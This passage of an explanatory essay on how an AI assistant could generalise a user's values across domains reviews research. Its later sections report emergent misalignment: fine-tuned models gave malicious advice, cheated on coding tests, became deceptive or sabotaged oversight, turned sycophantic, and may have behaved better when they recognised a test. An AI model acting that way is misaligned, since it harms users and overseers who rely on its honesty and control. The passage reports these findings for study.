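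This is the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx gives an everyday example: he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had the chance to show it by running away from one. He represents a person's values as a function $V$, which assigns each outcome a number for how the person would judge it if they encountered it, even if they have never thought about it. People can show or describe only some of these values, so a learner's model of $V$ could match all of those and still be wrong about the rest.

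The problem gets worse as systems become more capable. A program that picks the next song only has to predict the user's taste in music, while a system that could reshape an economy would have to predict how people value outcomes that have never occurred.

Statistics can help with some of these predictions. Spotify can predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. But de Font-Reaulx doubts that this works for values that depend on someone's personal circumstances, and it can't work for unprecedented events.

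### Inferring one value from another

His own answer is that people value many things as means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens health, which nearly everyone values. Likewise, a learner that knows Miriam wants to avoid the flu, and believes a vaccine would help, can predict that she will want the vaccine. It can also infer from her wanting the vaccine that she wants to avoid the flu.

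De Font-Reaulx gives a general formula for the value of an outcome $o$:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$r(o)$ is the outcome's intrinsic value, which is what it is worth to the person for its own sake. The $x_i$ are the other outcomes that the person thinks it affects. The impact on each one is the difference in expected value between $o$ happening and $o$ not happening:

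$$\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

Here $\neg x$ means that $x$ does not happen, and the probabilities are the person's own.

Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam, that avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, then

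$$V(\text{vaccinated}) = (-100 \times 0.05) - (-100 \times 0.20) = 15$$

If she knows she is immune, the two risks are equal and the vaccine is worth nothing to her. If she isn't immune but dislikes needles enough to give vaccination an intrinsic value of −4, the vaccine is worth 11.

An ordinary utility function could store the −100 and the 15, but not the fact that the −100 explains the 15. Suppose Miriam's doctor then offers a pill that cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. A learner could work out that the pill is worth 10 to her if it had stored why she wants the vaccine, but not from the two numbers alone.

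In an appendix, de Font-Reaulx corrects the formula in two ways, because ordinary conditional probabilities don't distinguish causes from signs. Suppose a fire is worth −10,000 to the user, and the chance of a fire is 10% when the smoke alarm is sounding and 0.01% when it isn't. The formula then gives a sounding alarm a value of −999, so the assistant might disconnect the alarm to help the user. The first correction replaces $o$ with $\mathrm{do}(o)$, an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causality that represents someone making $o$ happen without changing its usual causes. Setting off the alarm by hand doesn't make a fire more likely, so the impact drops to zero. The second correction replaces the probability of $x$ given $o$ with the probability that $x$ would happen if $o$ were to happen, so only effects of $o$ count.

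The builders would also have to choose the list of affected outcomes carefully. Miriam's −100 for flu might consist of −70 for being ill and −30 for missing a week of work. If the list also includes missed work as a separate outcome, the formula counts that loss twice and makes the vaccine seem to be worth 19.5. Because the formula adds up the impacts, it also goes wrong when the affected outcomes interact, as a plain sum of local utilities does.

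### What the inference can't supply

With the formula, the assistant can infer something about privacy from evidence about money alone. Suppose the user believes that sharing heart-rate readings would raise the chance of a €400 increase in their premium from 5% to 30%. Sharing the readings is then worth −€100 to the user, so the assistant should turn down any offer of less than €100 for them.

But the user may also simply dislike being watched. That dislike is part of $r(o)$, and evidence about money cannot reveal it. If the dislike is worth another −€200, the assistant will accept an offer of €150 that the user would have refused. The method predicts instrumental values but cannot predict an intrinsic value that first appears in the new domain.

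How much this matters depends on how many intrinsic values people have. If there are only a few, such as health, safety and the company of others, a new domain will rarely add another. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of unprecedented catastrophes. Nobody has shown by their behaviour how much they would mind one, but it is easy to predict that they would, because it would damage nearly everything else they care about. The example is convincing but easy, because the values the learner already knows about all support the same prediction. The doorbell camera is harder, because it might prevent a burglary but would also film every friend who visits. To predict what the user thinks of it, the assistant needs to know how strongly the user holds the values on each side.

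The assistant also needs to know the user's beliefs. Someone who skips a vaccination may not mind the flu, or may think the vaccine doesn't work. Someone who happily shares their readings may not care about privacy, or may never have imagined that an insurer would use them. In an unfamiliar domain, the user may have no beliefs about the consequences, so the assistant would have to guess what they would think once they knew more.

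A person's values can also depend on false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the facts.

The paper reports no experiment, and he knows of no inverse reinforcement learning method that includes this hierarchy of values. He cites a large body of neuroscience in which expected-value calculations explain much of human motivation. This supports the claim that the hierarchy exists, but a learner would still have to infer it from outside the person.

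### Predicting preferences from personality

A learner can also look for traits that show up in many domains, without working out what purpose anyone's values serve. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It describes a friend who finds parties draining, avoids small talk and once mentioned a rooftop mixer. A system that matches by topic might suggest the mixer for Saturday night, but someone who had noticed the friend's introversion would not.

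Zhao and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, each with four options, one of which fitted the user's hidden preference. The models saw either no preferences or several from unrelated domains. They ran the test on an existing benchmark and on their own new dataset, which covers the traits more evenly and has more tempting wrong answers.

| Preferences shown to the model | Accuracy on the existing benchmark | Accuracy on the new dataset |
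|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25% | 25.75% |
| Five that reflect a mixture of traits | 67.5% | 29.25% |
| Five that share the relevant trait | 82.5% | 63% |
| The same five plus two that don't fit | 72.9% | 61.75% |

Evidence from other domains clearly helps when it reflects the right trait. On the new dataset, predictions based on a mixture of preferences were barely more accurate than guessing, which would score 25%. A real user's history is a mixture without trait labels. When the system had to find the useful preferences itself, a search method trained to recognise personality raised accuracy from 30% to 43%.

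The preferences were also synthetic. For the new dataset, Zhao and colleagues generated each one to express a particular trait, so the link between a person's taste in films and their taste in holidays was built in. The results show that language models can use such a link, but not how strong it is in real people. A check with 15 people gives some evidence that it exists. They took a personality test and answered questions matched to their strongest trait, and their approval rate for the predicted answers was 91%.

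Even 82.5% accuracy means a mistake in about one case in six. That error rate would be fine for recommending films, but not for deciding who sees a child's medical records.

### Generalising to similar actions

People also predict each other's judgements by similarity. Anyone who objects to stealing sweets will probably object to stealing coins. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) reports an early test of whether machines can do the same. The test used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver. Some people rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, including fairness, honesty and loyalty, and others rated how similar the actions were to one another.

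A simple learning agent then got feedback on 25 of the actions and had to choose well among the other 25. It compared actions using a fixed measure of similarity from one of 20 language models. The closer this measure was to people's judgments of similarity, the better the agent usually did on actions it had never tried. For nine of the ten values, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.77.

As a check, Wynn and colleagues also gave the agent a useless measure of similarity, based on the length of each description. While learning about morality with this measure, the agent chose an immoral action about 438 times in 1,000, compared with about 18 times in 1,000 when it used people's own similarity ratings.

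Difficulty was the exception among the ten values, with a correlation close to zero. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ in what they consider difficult. That is a bad sign for a household assistant, which needs to know what its particular user values. The other ratings were averages over 20 people, so they reflect what people in general think.

The agent also learned each value separately, with feedback on that value, so it never had to predict anything about honesty from what it had learned about fairness. The experiment shows that a human-like sense of similarity helps a learner extend a value to new actions, which is easier than predicting one value from another.

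### Recognising a value in a new domain

Before the assistant can apply what it knows about a value, it has to notice when the value is at stake. This can be hard because the same value may look different in each domain. Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* that safety means seat belts when people talk about driving and face masks when they talk about a pandemic.

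They trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise moral values in about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including a presidential election and Hurricane Sandy. The labels were a virtue and a vice for each of the five moral foundations, plus "nonmoral". They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the tweets that express a value and rarely reports a value that isn't there. The first column of scores below gives common labels more weight, and the second weights all labels equally.

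| Training data | F1 on the new topic, common labels count more | F1 on the new topic, all labels count equally |
|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "nonmoral") | 46.0 | 5.6 |
| The six other topics | 64.8 | 45.1 |
| The new topic | 73.1 | 46.7 |
| The six other topics, then the new one | 74.2 | 54.2 |

Much of what the classifier learned from six topics carried over to the seventh. Variety in the training topics mattered a lot. A classifier trained on one topic and tested on the other six scored only 53.3 on the first measure, compared with 45.9 for always answering "nonmoral". Transfer failed for some topics. On tweets about hate speech, nearly all of which the annotators had labelled nonmoral, the classifier trained on the other six topics scored 83.9, compared with 92.2 for always answering "nonmoral".

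A classifier that has trained on other domains can learn a new one from little evidence. After training on the other topics, the classifier needed only 10% of the tweets on the new topic to match one trained on 90% of those tweets alone. But this extra training made it worse at the old topics. With the full training set for the new topic, its average score on the old ones fell from 73.4 to 66.2.

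*Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) objects that these "domains" are only topics within a single Twitter dataset. Naranbat, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models*, tested a bigger change by moving classifiers between Twitter and Reddit. Performance fell by 14.9% from Twitter to Reddit but by only 1.5% in the other direction, so if one domain helps with another, builders can't assume the reverse. Authority was the least consistent label across the two platforms, and loyalty the most. The annotators also used different lists of values. The Reddit dataset separates equality from proportionality, and Naranbat and colleagues had to merge them to match the single "fairness" label on Twitter.

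Newer language models make some of this training unnecessary. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 16 datasets, from tweets to descriptions of other cultures. On unfamiliar kinds of text, a language model given only instructions often did better than classifiers trained specifically on moral values. Training the language model on a small set of moral examples often made it generalise worse.

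They also found that asking about all the values together works better. When a model scored all five moral foundations at once instead of one at a time, its F1 score on Reddit comments rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for sanctity (1 is perfect). Asking about one foundation at a time, but telling the model which of the other four were present, worked about as well. This counts against keeping the learners for different domains strictly separate, because whether a comment concerns loyalty is evidence about whether it also concerns authority.

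All these classifiers recognise values in text. An assistant with the same ability could tell that a doorbell camera raises a privacy question, but wouldn't know how much privacy matters to the user.

### When a familiar concept comes apart

Sometimes the evidence from familiar domains fits several predictions equally well. Two people might agree about every medical decision they have ever faced, even though one cares about being healthy and the other about keeping the body they were born with. If a surgeon could replace their organs with better artificial ones, the first might accept and the second refuse. Their earlier choices would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, utilitarians and religious traditionalists agree that people should give to charity and shouldn't steal from the poor, but they have very different ideas of a perfect world.

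People do learn each other's values, although no two brains represent the world in quite the same way. A visitor to a foreign country can usually work out what would offend the hosts. But visitors mostly face ordinary situations and can ask what people mean, so their success is weaker evidence of how well anyone could predict the hosts' views on artificial organs.

Armstrong, who proposed using preferences about preferences to set weights, calls this model splintering. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he defines it as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built a goal. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the concept to the new situation.

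Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The expression and the word always match, so the AI has no reason to distinguish them. If it later gains the ability to change the words, it can produce pictures of unsmiling people with "happy" written on them, and it has to decide whether the reward was for the expression or the word. In Armstrong's approach, the AI detects that the two no longer match and lists the possible interpretations of the reward, instead of silently choosing one.

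The number of candidates can be huge. If every training image shows a zero above a zero or a one above a one, people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But each curve of each digit would also be enough to sort the images. Armstrong's group found that unlabelled images help narrow down the candidates. If the AI sees many images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ and that this distinction is worth asking about.

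The household assistant could use new offers in the same way. The user might always have refused to give shops a phone number, either because they dislike marketing calls or because they don't want companies to have their data. Both explanations lead to the same predictions until someone offers the user a camera that sends footage to its manufacturer but involves no marketing calls. The assistant can then tell that it needs to distinguish between the explanations, even before the user answers.

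Some concepts have only one sensible extension. For example, a car painted a new colour is still a car. Other concepts have several. The everyday idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel. Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolating human values must succeed or that it must fail. He points to the statement that "all men are created equal", which people eventually extended to votes for women, although its writers had not intended that.

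### Which predictions anyone can check

A wrong extrapolation is more dangerous if no one could discover it in time. A system relies on transfer learning if it can work correctly only by applying what it learned from cases people can check to cases they can't.

Predicting which groceries the user would approve doesn't require this. The builders can't check every possible order, but they could check any one of them by asking the user. Suppose they have ten candidate predictors and only one is good. Whenever the candidates disagree about an order, the assistant can ask the user and give less weight to the ones that were wrong. After enough questions, its predictions will be nearly as good as the best candidate's.

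If a stroke leaves the user unable to communicate, nobody can ask what treatment they want, so predicting it relies on transfer. The builders can check predictions about minor illnesses and hope that a method that works there also works for serious ones. The two kinds of case are alike, which gives some reason for hope, but it is hard to trust a method in a domain where no one can tell whether it is working.

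The problem is worse when the things people can check aren't even similar to the things that matter. Suppose the builders choose a model of Miriam's values because it predicts her behaviour well, and then have the assistant maximise the values it describes. The model could predict every trip to the clinic and still be wrong about why she goes, so the assistant might arrange vaccinations she doesn't need.

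Learning one domain at a time can therefore be safe or unsafe with the same learner, depending on how the assistant uses its predictions. If it predicts that the user would refuse the doorbell camera and then asks, the user can correct a mistake by answering one question. If it accepts or refuses on the user's behalf, it is relying on transfer from the domains it has already learned.

### Asking instead of extrapolating

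Armstrong thinks that some version of concept extrapolation will always be the core of the alignment problem. He told AXRP that people want AI to bring about a flourishing world, but nobody has a definition of flourishing that covers every future an AI could create. On this view, a powerful system has to extrapolate people's values.

One reply is that an AI could learn to act in ways that people find normal. Defenders of Armstrong's view answer that normal results can come from abnormal methods. An AI might make an ordinary video to persuade someone of something reasonable, but choose colours that hypnotise that particular viewer. Someone checking the video would see nothing wrong with it.

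Another reply is that the AI could ask the user. If the answer depends on how the question is worded, the AI could also ask how the user would like such questions to be worded. But knowing when to ask already takes some knowledge of values. A robot has no reason to ask before moving six centimetres to the right, unless the move would crush a cat against a wall. An AI that aimed only to satisfy the rule about asking could also word its questions to get the answers it preferred.

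Those who favour asking point out that people help others all the time without knowing how the people they help would judge every strange situation. A considerate person could even help an alien by being very careful at first and learning what it cares about. Opponents reply that this would take a good theory of the alien's mind, and that a helper without one would project human assumptions onto it.

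Both sides accept that an AI can be safe without knowing all of a person's values, but they disagree about how much it has to know to ask useful questions. For the doorbell camera, it probably doesn't have to know much, because the decision can wait, the user can answer, and the assistant can tell that it has no evidence about privacy. It could list the explanations that fit the user's past choices and ask a question that would help distinguish between them, such as whether the user would mind a company storing footage of their front door if the company never contacted them.

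Asking users works less well when they have no settled view. They can give confident but contradictory answers about situations far from their experience, and the questions the assistant is least sure about will often be the ones the user finds hardest. If the assistant treats every answer as equally reliable, the least reliable answers will influence it most. It could instead ask each question in several ways, explain the likely consequences, and put less trust in answers that keep changing.

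In an emergency, the assistant may not be able to ask the user. If the user is unconscious and a paramedic wants their heart-rate readings, the assistant has to extrapolate. The inference from means to ends is fairly safe here, because the readings could help save the user's life, and most of what the user values depends on their surviving.

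## How training on one domain changes a model's conduct in others

The builders of the household assistant will probably start with a language model and train it further on health, then privacy, then money. Each round changes the same network, so training on money can also change what the assistant does about health. This training spillover changes the model's own conduct, whoever the user is. When one narrow piece of training went badly wrong, researchers saw that spillover could reach far beyond the domain being trained.

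### How bad advice spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. After this additional training, called fine-tuning, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment and found that training on wrong answers about subjects other than code can also make a model misaligned. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions from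 Betley and colleagues' work. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. All eight kinds of wrong advice had about the same effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This matters for the household assistant because its builders are likely to miss subtle errors. If a broker who earns commission writes the training examples about money, those examples could make the assistant worse on health and privacy as well as on money. How much worse would depend on the share of wrong answers in the data.

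Safety training made little difference to these results. A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one.

### Whether training selects a character

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, so it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Someone who hands over insecure code without a warning seems more like a malicious character than a competent, honest helper. Fine-tuning on insecure code can therefore make the model more likely to play the malicious character, even when it answers questions unrelated to code.

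If this is right, the same behaviour should spread differently when it suggests a different character, and there is some evidence that it does. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* describes experiments in which researchers explicitly told models to misbehave during training. The models were then less likely to misbehave once the instruction was gone, perhaps because misbehaving on request is consistent with being an obedient assistant. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a similar difference in the first step of fine-tuning. Insecure code pushed a model towards broad misalignment more strongly than the same code with an educational framing.

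Wang and colleagues offer another argument, which is that very little information is enough to cause the effect. They trained versions of o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding wrong answers instead of providing wrong answers to copy. A reward is a single number, so it carries almost no information about what a malicious person is like. The models still became misaligned in many cases, which suggests that they already had a representation of such a person. Some of their written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

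The most direct evidence comes from the models' internal activity, which Wang and colleagues studied with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity down into separate features, many of which people can interpret. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning and tested the effect of turning each one up or down. Ten strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they call the toxic persona feature, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the fine-tuned models' misconduct.

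Nadaf identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that represent such characters, and removed them throughout fine-tuning. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had received no harmful training raised the share as high as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, which may be the only reason the misalignment didn't spread. Nadaf tested only one model.

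Other results are harder to fit to the explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, confirmed in four open models that turning such features up or down controls misalignment. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to the features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. If harmful training works by strengthening a villainous character, the stories should have had the same effect.

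This may still fit the character explanation, because the model only reads about a villain in a story, whereas training on a villain's answers makes the assistant speak as one. If so, the assistant could learn from a novel about a swindler without becoming one, which would somewhat reassure its developers. But the character explanation would be incomplete, because the effect would depend on whether the model reads about the character or speaks as the character, as well as on what the character is like.

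Wang and colleagues also found that misconduct sometimes spread only partially. Training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on natural human-written text caused broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. These cases are evidence against the idea that a single switch determines whether a model's character is good or bad.

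Harmful training may also reduce the range of characters a model can portray. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models that role-play various people while answering questionnaires. The internal activity of a model trained on insecure code varied along fewer directions than that of the original model or a model trained on secure code. If harmful training makes it harder for a model to distinguish between people, restoring its good behavior might not be enough for a household assistant, which has to predict what a particular person wants.

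Misconduct of this kind is fairly easy to undo, at least on the usual tests. After a model was trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment. Builders who train one domain at a time could therefore correct a bad round of training with few examples, but only if they test for misconduct outside the domain they have just trained.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

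Training on good advice might improve a model's conduct everywhere, just as training on bad advice can worsen it. Akshay Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong and accepting correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that each tested one trait in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or education. Every conversation came with criteria for a good response, and the trained model's reward depended on meeting them.

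The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. For comparison, they trained another model with the same amount of computing power on the usual data alone. In the strictest test, all of the new conversations were about health, and the evaluations were about other things:

| New training data | Evaluations | Better than the comparison model | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average gain |
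|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health only | 19, none about health | 17 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 points |
| All twelve domains | 53, some about health | 44 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 points |

Some of the gains from health training were large. One evaluation gives models coding tasks that are impossible to do properly and checks whether they cheat. The score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The rise from 0.840 to 0.877 on the general test of misalignment could easily have been due to chance.

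The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, training on conversations from every domain except health and science. The model still improved on evaluations of physical and mental health advice, by about as much as when the training included those subjects.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then tested whether a model might improve just by seeing difficult conversations. They trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the original rewards improved on seven. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the topic of the conversations.

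The improvement may also have come from more frequent refusals. The model trained on all twelve domains refused 23.9% of the requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers counted only the cases that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. But the gains nearly disappeared on two tests that matter a great deal for safety, with differences of +0.002 on a test for scheming and −0.003 on the test for deception in written reasoning. Much of the apparent improvement on those two tests may have come from refusals.

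A model could also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. That is harder to recognise in the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of OpenAI's products. The model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. This figure is probably a better guide than the 9.1 points to what users would notice.

OpenAI tested its own models in this study, partly on its own evaluations, so the result needs independent replication. The evaluations also overlap with the training, because the health conversations rewarded traits such as truthfulness and several of the other evaluations tested honesty in some form. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits underlie many kinds of good conduct.

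The model in this experiment practised several values in one setting, health. The results are good evidence that values a model practises in one setting carry over to others. They do not establish that practising one value, such as honesty, improves another, such as respect for privacy.

### Whether the good conduct lasts

The household assistant's builders would also like a good round of training to survive a bad one. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell:

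| Evaluation | Fall without the earlier reinforcement learning | Fall after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (health) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional (health) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The fine-tuning made both models much worse at giving medical advice, as intended. Outside medicine, the model that had received beneficial training deteriorated far less. However, the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

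Hostile instructions also affected the model with beneficial training less. When the comparison model was prompted to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144. The score of the model with beneficial training fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about the same amount when prompted to act as a careful adviser, so the training had not made the model less responsive to instructions in general.

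### How closely different kinds of good conduct go together

Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether models that do well on one alignment evaluation also do well on others. They scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations and calculated the rank correlation between every pair of evaluations. This correlation is 1 if both evaluations put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.107. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of cases, so the link is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

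Part of the correlation came from general ability, since the average fell to 0.063 after the researchers controlled for each model's performance in mathematics, science and coding. Even two tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score instead of doing the task) gave different results. If one general character determined all of a model's conduct, the correlations should be much higher. However, the 13 models all came from one company and may differ too little for a strong pattern to appear.

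Training can have large effects on several test scores even when those scores are only weakly correlated across models. Similarly, people's heights and incomes may be only weakly related, but a famine can lower both. The builders can infer little about an assistant's other scores from a good score for honesty in medical conversations, but training it to be honest there may still raise several scores.

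### Measuring spillover from one value to another

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, by Andy Liu and colleagues, measures spillover between values rather than between settings. They took 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These are specific habits, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, being considerate towards third parties or avoiding unnecessary warnings. Existing datasets contained enough pairs of better and worse responses to train on 49 of them.

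In one study, researchers trained a separate copy of a model on each of 66 values, then scored every copy on all 66. They repeated this with four open models and two training methods. In one method the model learns from pairs of responses, and in the other it learns to copy good examples. To score the copies, the researchers used ConflictScope to generate 11,188 scenarios in which values conflict.

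A model's adherence to a value is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well its actions support the value, averaged over the scenarios in which that value is at stake. Let $a$ be the adherence to value $v_2$ before training on $v_1$, and $a'$ the adherence afterwards. The generalization score is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

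If adherence rises, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If adherence falls, the score is negative, and its size is the share of the existing adherence that the model lost. Suppose the household assistant's adherence to privacy is 0.60 before the builders train it to give honest feedback. A rise to 0.70 is a gain of 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, so the score is 0.25. A fall to 0.45 is a loss of 0.15 out of the existing 0.60, so the score is −0.25.

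Using the top line for both cases would exaggerate some losses. If adherence fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the top line would give −3 and the bottom line about −0.16. A few scores like −3 would dominate any average.

The training worked on the values it targeted, with average scores between 0.26 and 0.42 depending on the model and method, but it also changed other values substantially. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller of their two Qwen models on pairs of responses, the average score on the trained value was 0.33, and the average size of the change in the other values was 0.18. The worst case was −0.79, meaning the model lost almost four fifths of its adherence to a value the training did not target.

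These scores cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's results because each scenario makes the model choose between two values, so raising one value's score usually lowers another's. The method is good at finding which values rise and fall together, but it could hardly detect an improvement in all of them at once.

### Predicting spillover before training

Running 49 training rounds for every new model would be expensive, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to predict the scores in advance. It was almost useless to take the obvious approach of predicting spillover from how similarly two values are defined. The rank correlation between similarity of wording and the actual scores was 0.05.

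Comparing the model's internal activity worked much better. One of the best methods has the model write responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, then averages the model's internal activity over each group and subtracts one average from the other. The difference, called a persona vector, represents the value in the model. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one is more likely to strengthen the other. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45.

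No similarity measure could predict the scores perfectly, because it gives each pair of domains a single value, while training on honesty may affect privacy more than the reverse. Liu and colleagues estimate that the highest possible correlation for such a measure is about 0.89. A correlation of 0.45 explains only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings. The builders could use persona vectors to decide which side effects to test for first, but they would still need to test for all of them.

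Different models showed similar patterns of spillover when trained with the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between any two models' scores. Between the two methods, the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, even within the same model. The training examples also differed, so either the method or the examples could be responsible. For a builder relying on someone else's results, a difference in model is therefore less of a concern than a difference in training method or examples.

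### Grouping values by spillover

Builders who divide values by kind could use these patterns to draw the boundaries. Liu and colleagues calculated persona vectors for 266 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, and sorted them into four groups:

- **Attunement:** supporting the user's relationships and emotional growth.
- **Rigor:** careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well.
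- **Stewardship:** the long-term welfare of society and consideration for third parties.
- **Integrity:** professional norms and intellectual honesty.

They compared this grouping, which they call ValueMap, with two existing ones. They measured how many standard deviations better each grouping matched the actual spillover than random groups of the same sizes did. ValueMap scored 2.61, a grouping based on theories of human values, such as Schwartz's, scored 1.62, and one based on written descriptions scored 0.95. ValueMap did best even on models that were not used to build it.

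None of ValueMap's four groups corresponds to health, privacy or money. The values that change together in a model are mostly ways of behaving towards a user, while the household assistant's domains are things the user cares about. ValueMap is useful for working out which training rounds might interfere with each other, but its groups would be a poor list of what to ask the user about.

Similar values also seem to hold up better together. Liu and colleagues picked 64 sets of six values, ranging from very similar to very different according to their persona vectors, and trained one model on each set. To test whether each model would stick to its values under pressure, they inserted a reply that violated one of them into the conversation, as though the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". Models with more similar values returned to those values more often, with a correlation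 of 0.43, but similarity in how the values were worded did not predict how often models returned to them.

Builders of a household assistant can treat this as a warning and test the assistant more thoroughly when its set of values is very mixed, especially in long conversations where an early mistake could influence everything that follows. They can't make the set more stable by replacing concern for money with something closer to concern for health, because the values are the user's.

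### When good values have bad side effects

Training a value that sounds harmless can also make a model worse. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses in a warmer style and then trained other models to be warm. The rewrites had to use caring language, reassure users and validate their feelings without changing any facts. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, the warmer models made substantially more errors and became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. They were also more likely to promote conspiracy theories and give problematic advice.

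False examples are an unlikely cause, because the instructions required the facts to be preserved. A more plausible cause is that the model represents validating feelings and validating beliefs similarly. If a user tells the household assistant that they are frightened of a medicine and have decided to stop taking it, a warm reply acknowledges the fear, but a slightly too warm reply also agrees with the decision.

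The problem isn't limited to warmth. Liu and colleagues also describe work by Arora and colleagues (2026), whose models flattered users more and agreed with them more readily after learning several different beneficial values. This may be consistent with OpenAI's seemingly conflicting results, because OpenAI's conversations included values that discourage flattery, such as truthfulness, and its criteria listed the failures to avoid. Training only on kindness has no such check on flattery. The label "beneficial" therefore doesn't reliably predict what will spread, and builders need to test for particular side effects, such as flattery, after every round of training.

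### Whether the order of training matters

An assistant that learns one domain at a time has to learn them in some order. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of order in a very simple world. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them to reach a different object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first.

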